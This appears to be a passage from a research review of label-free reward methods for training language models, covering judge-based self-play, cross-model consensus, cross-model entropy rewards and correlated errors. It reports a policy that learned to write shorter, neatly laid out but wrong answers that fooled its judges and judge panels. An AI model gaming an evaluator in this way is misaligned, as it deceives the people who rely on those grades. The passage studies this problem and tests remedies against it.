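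### Self-play against a judge

A policy can also learn from a judge that grades its answers without a reference answer. In July 2026, Zhou tested this with a policy and judge that both started as Qwen3-4B. The policy answered school mathematics problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%. In each of two rounds, it wrote four answers to each of 128 problems, judged them, and trained to prefer accepted answers to rejected ones. Zhou also checked the answers against the correct ones but did not use the results in training.

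On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The policy had learned to write more convincing wrong answers, which were shorter and neatly laid out but had incorrect arithmetic. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy stayed flat, so the gap had widened because of the judge's reward.

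The possible damage depends on how often the policy is wrong. If a is its accuracy, f the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and n the share of right answers it rejects, then

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − a)f − an

The gap can't exceed 1 − a, where a is the policy's accuracy. At an accuracy of 0.20 the limit is 0.80, and the measured gap was 0.74. When Zhou let the policy reason at length, its accuracy started between 0.76 and 0.88, and the gap was only 0.09 to 0.13. The headline result therefore comes from a deliberately weakened policy. But people most want label-free rewards for tasks that a model can barely do, where accuracy is also low.

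Adding judges from other model families didn't solve the problem. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, all of which had to accept an answer, accepted 44% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards in the mildest of three runs. The average across the three runs was 65%. Using the panel as the reward made the problem worse. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and a larger Qwen judge not used in training also became easier to fool.

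Zhou tested a remedy in which the judge commits to its own answer before using the policy's. A judge told to recompute the solution and reject the answer if unsure still accepted 72% of wrong answers. Requiring the judge to write down its own answer first cut this to about 1%. In a stricter version, the judge solves the problem without seeing the policy's answer, then accepts that answer only if the two match. Used as a training reward, this version accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy did not improve.

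This worked because the judge could solve 93% of the problems on its own. On programming tasks, committing first helped an 8-billion-parameter judge but made a 1.7-billion-parameter one slightly worse, because most of the smaller model's own solutions were wrong. The strict version also needs answers that can be compared by exact match.

In three of five runs with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, acceptance rose without any gain in accuracy. In the other two, acceptance stayed roughly level.

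### Consensus among other models

A policy's own votes can repeat its mistakes, which different models may not share. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) tested this by having three other models answer 6,000 school mathematics problems. The policy wrote eight solutions to each problem, and Liu fine-tuned it on up to two whose final answer matched the other models' consensus. Comparison runs kept solutions that matched either the policy's own majority answer or the true answer. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

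| Policy and target | MATH-500 | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, own majority | +1.5 | −2.3 | −0.7 |
| 1.5B, other models' consensus | +4.5 | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| 1.5B, true answers | +5.5 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| 7B, own majority | +9.0 | +3.7 | +3.3 |
| 7B, other models' consensus | +8.5 | +5.7 | +2.7 |
| 7B, true answers | +10.5 | +1.7 | +2.7 |

On MATH-500, training the smaller policy on consensus produced most of the gain that training on true answers did. For the larger policy, training on its own majority did slightly better than consensus on MATH-500 and GPQA, although Liu writes that consensus did at least as well on every benchmark. Each figure comes from a single run, and consensus beat true answers by four points on GSM8K, which suggests that differences of this size can be noise.

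Two of the three other models were 7-billion-parameter mathematics specialists, so the smaller policy may have gained because they were better at mathematics, not because their errors were different. The experiment also provides little evidence about collapse. The other models' answers stayed fixed, so the policy could not shift the target by changing its own answers, and it went through only one round of filtering and fine-tuning instead of prolonged optimization against the reward.

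### Cross-model entropy

Consensus rewards require final answers that can be counted. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) avoids this requirement by rewarding text to which a second model, the verifier, assigns high probability. The basic reward is the average log-probability that the verifier assigns to the answer's tokens. An answer whose tokens each have probability 0.5 scores −0.69, and one whose tokens each have probability 0.1 scores −2.30.

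Gorbett and Shirazi trained small models on general prompts, with an instruction-tuned Gemma model as the verifier, and had two other language models compare the answers. After training, Qwen2.5-0.5B won 71.4% of comparisons with its original version, and three other models without full instruction tuning won 55% to 61%. Two models that were already instruction-tuned won only 52.5% and 53.3%, with a standard error of about 1.8 points. The method won only 44% of comparisons with DPO on human-style preference labels, although Gorbett and Shirazi describe it as matching DPO.

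With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the policy, the win rate was 55.8% using a verifier with random weights, 63.0% using the policy's own base model, and 70.0% using the best verifier from another family. A different model therefore helps, but the policy's own base model was enough for 13 of the 20 percentage points gained over 50%.

The reward measures how typical an answer is rather than how good it is, so a bland reply can score higher than a specific and correct one. The highest possible reward goes to the text to which the verifier assigns the highest probability. Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that a policy could drift towards the verifier's style or collapse onto a few safe outputs. They saw neither, but did not test long training runs.

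### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between models is evidence only to the extent that their errors are independent. Liu found that, across five benchmarks, the average correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for models of the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. Using different families therefore reduces the correlation, but the errors are still far from independent.

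In Liu's model of a panel, some problems are harder than others for everyone. If M models each have accuracy a and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that all of them are wrong is the product of

((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j), with k = 1/ρ − 1

for j from 0 to M − 1. For three models that are each wrong 20% of the time, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Probability that all three are wrong |
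|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% |
| 0.47 | 8.2% |
| 0.68 | 12.6% |
| 1 | 20% |

Models that are all wrong may still give different answers. In mathematics they usually do, and the four models on one panel never all gave the same wrong answer on 530 competition-style problems. On GPQA they did so on six of 198 questions, but two of these turned out to be grading errors. In one of the other four, every model gave an energy per mole where the reference answer was per gram. On MMLU-Pro, where each question offers at most ten answers, the rate of unanimous error was 14%.

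Training can also make a panel's separate judgements less useful. After self-play, Zhou's three judges unanimously accepted 255 wrong answers that they had not all accepted before, including 117 that none of them had accepted. By then, correlation between the judges was only part of the problem. They individually accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of wrong answers, so independent judges with the same rates would have unanimously accepted 47%, compared with the actual 55%.

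Agreement between models is least reliable as a sign of correctness on preference pairs, because each pair has only two possible verdicts, so models that are all wrong must agree. In the example with a correlation of 0.47, a unanimous verdict on a pair would be wrong 11% of the time, compared with 1.5% if the errors were independent. If all three models favour longer answers, the agreement this bias produces can't be distinguished from agreement about quality.
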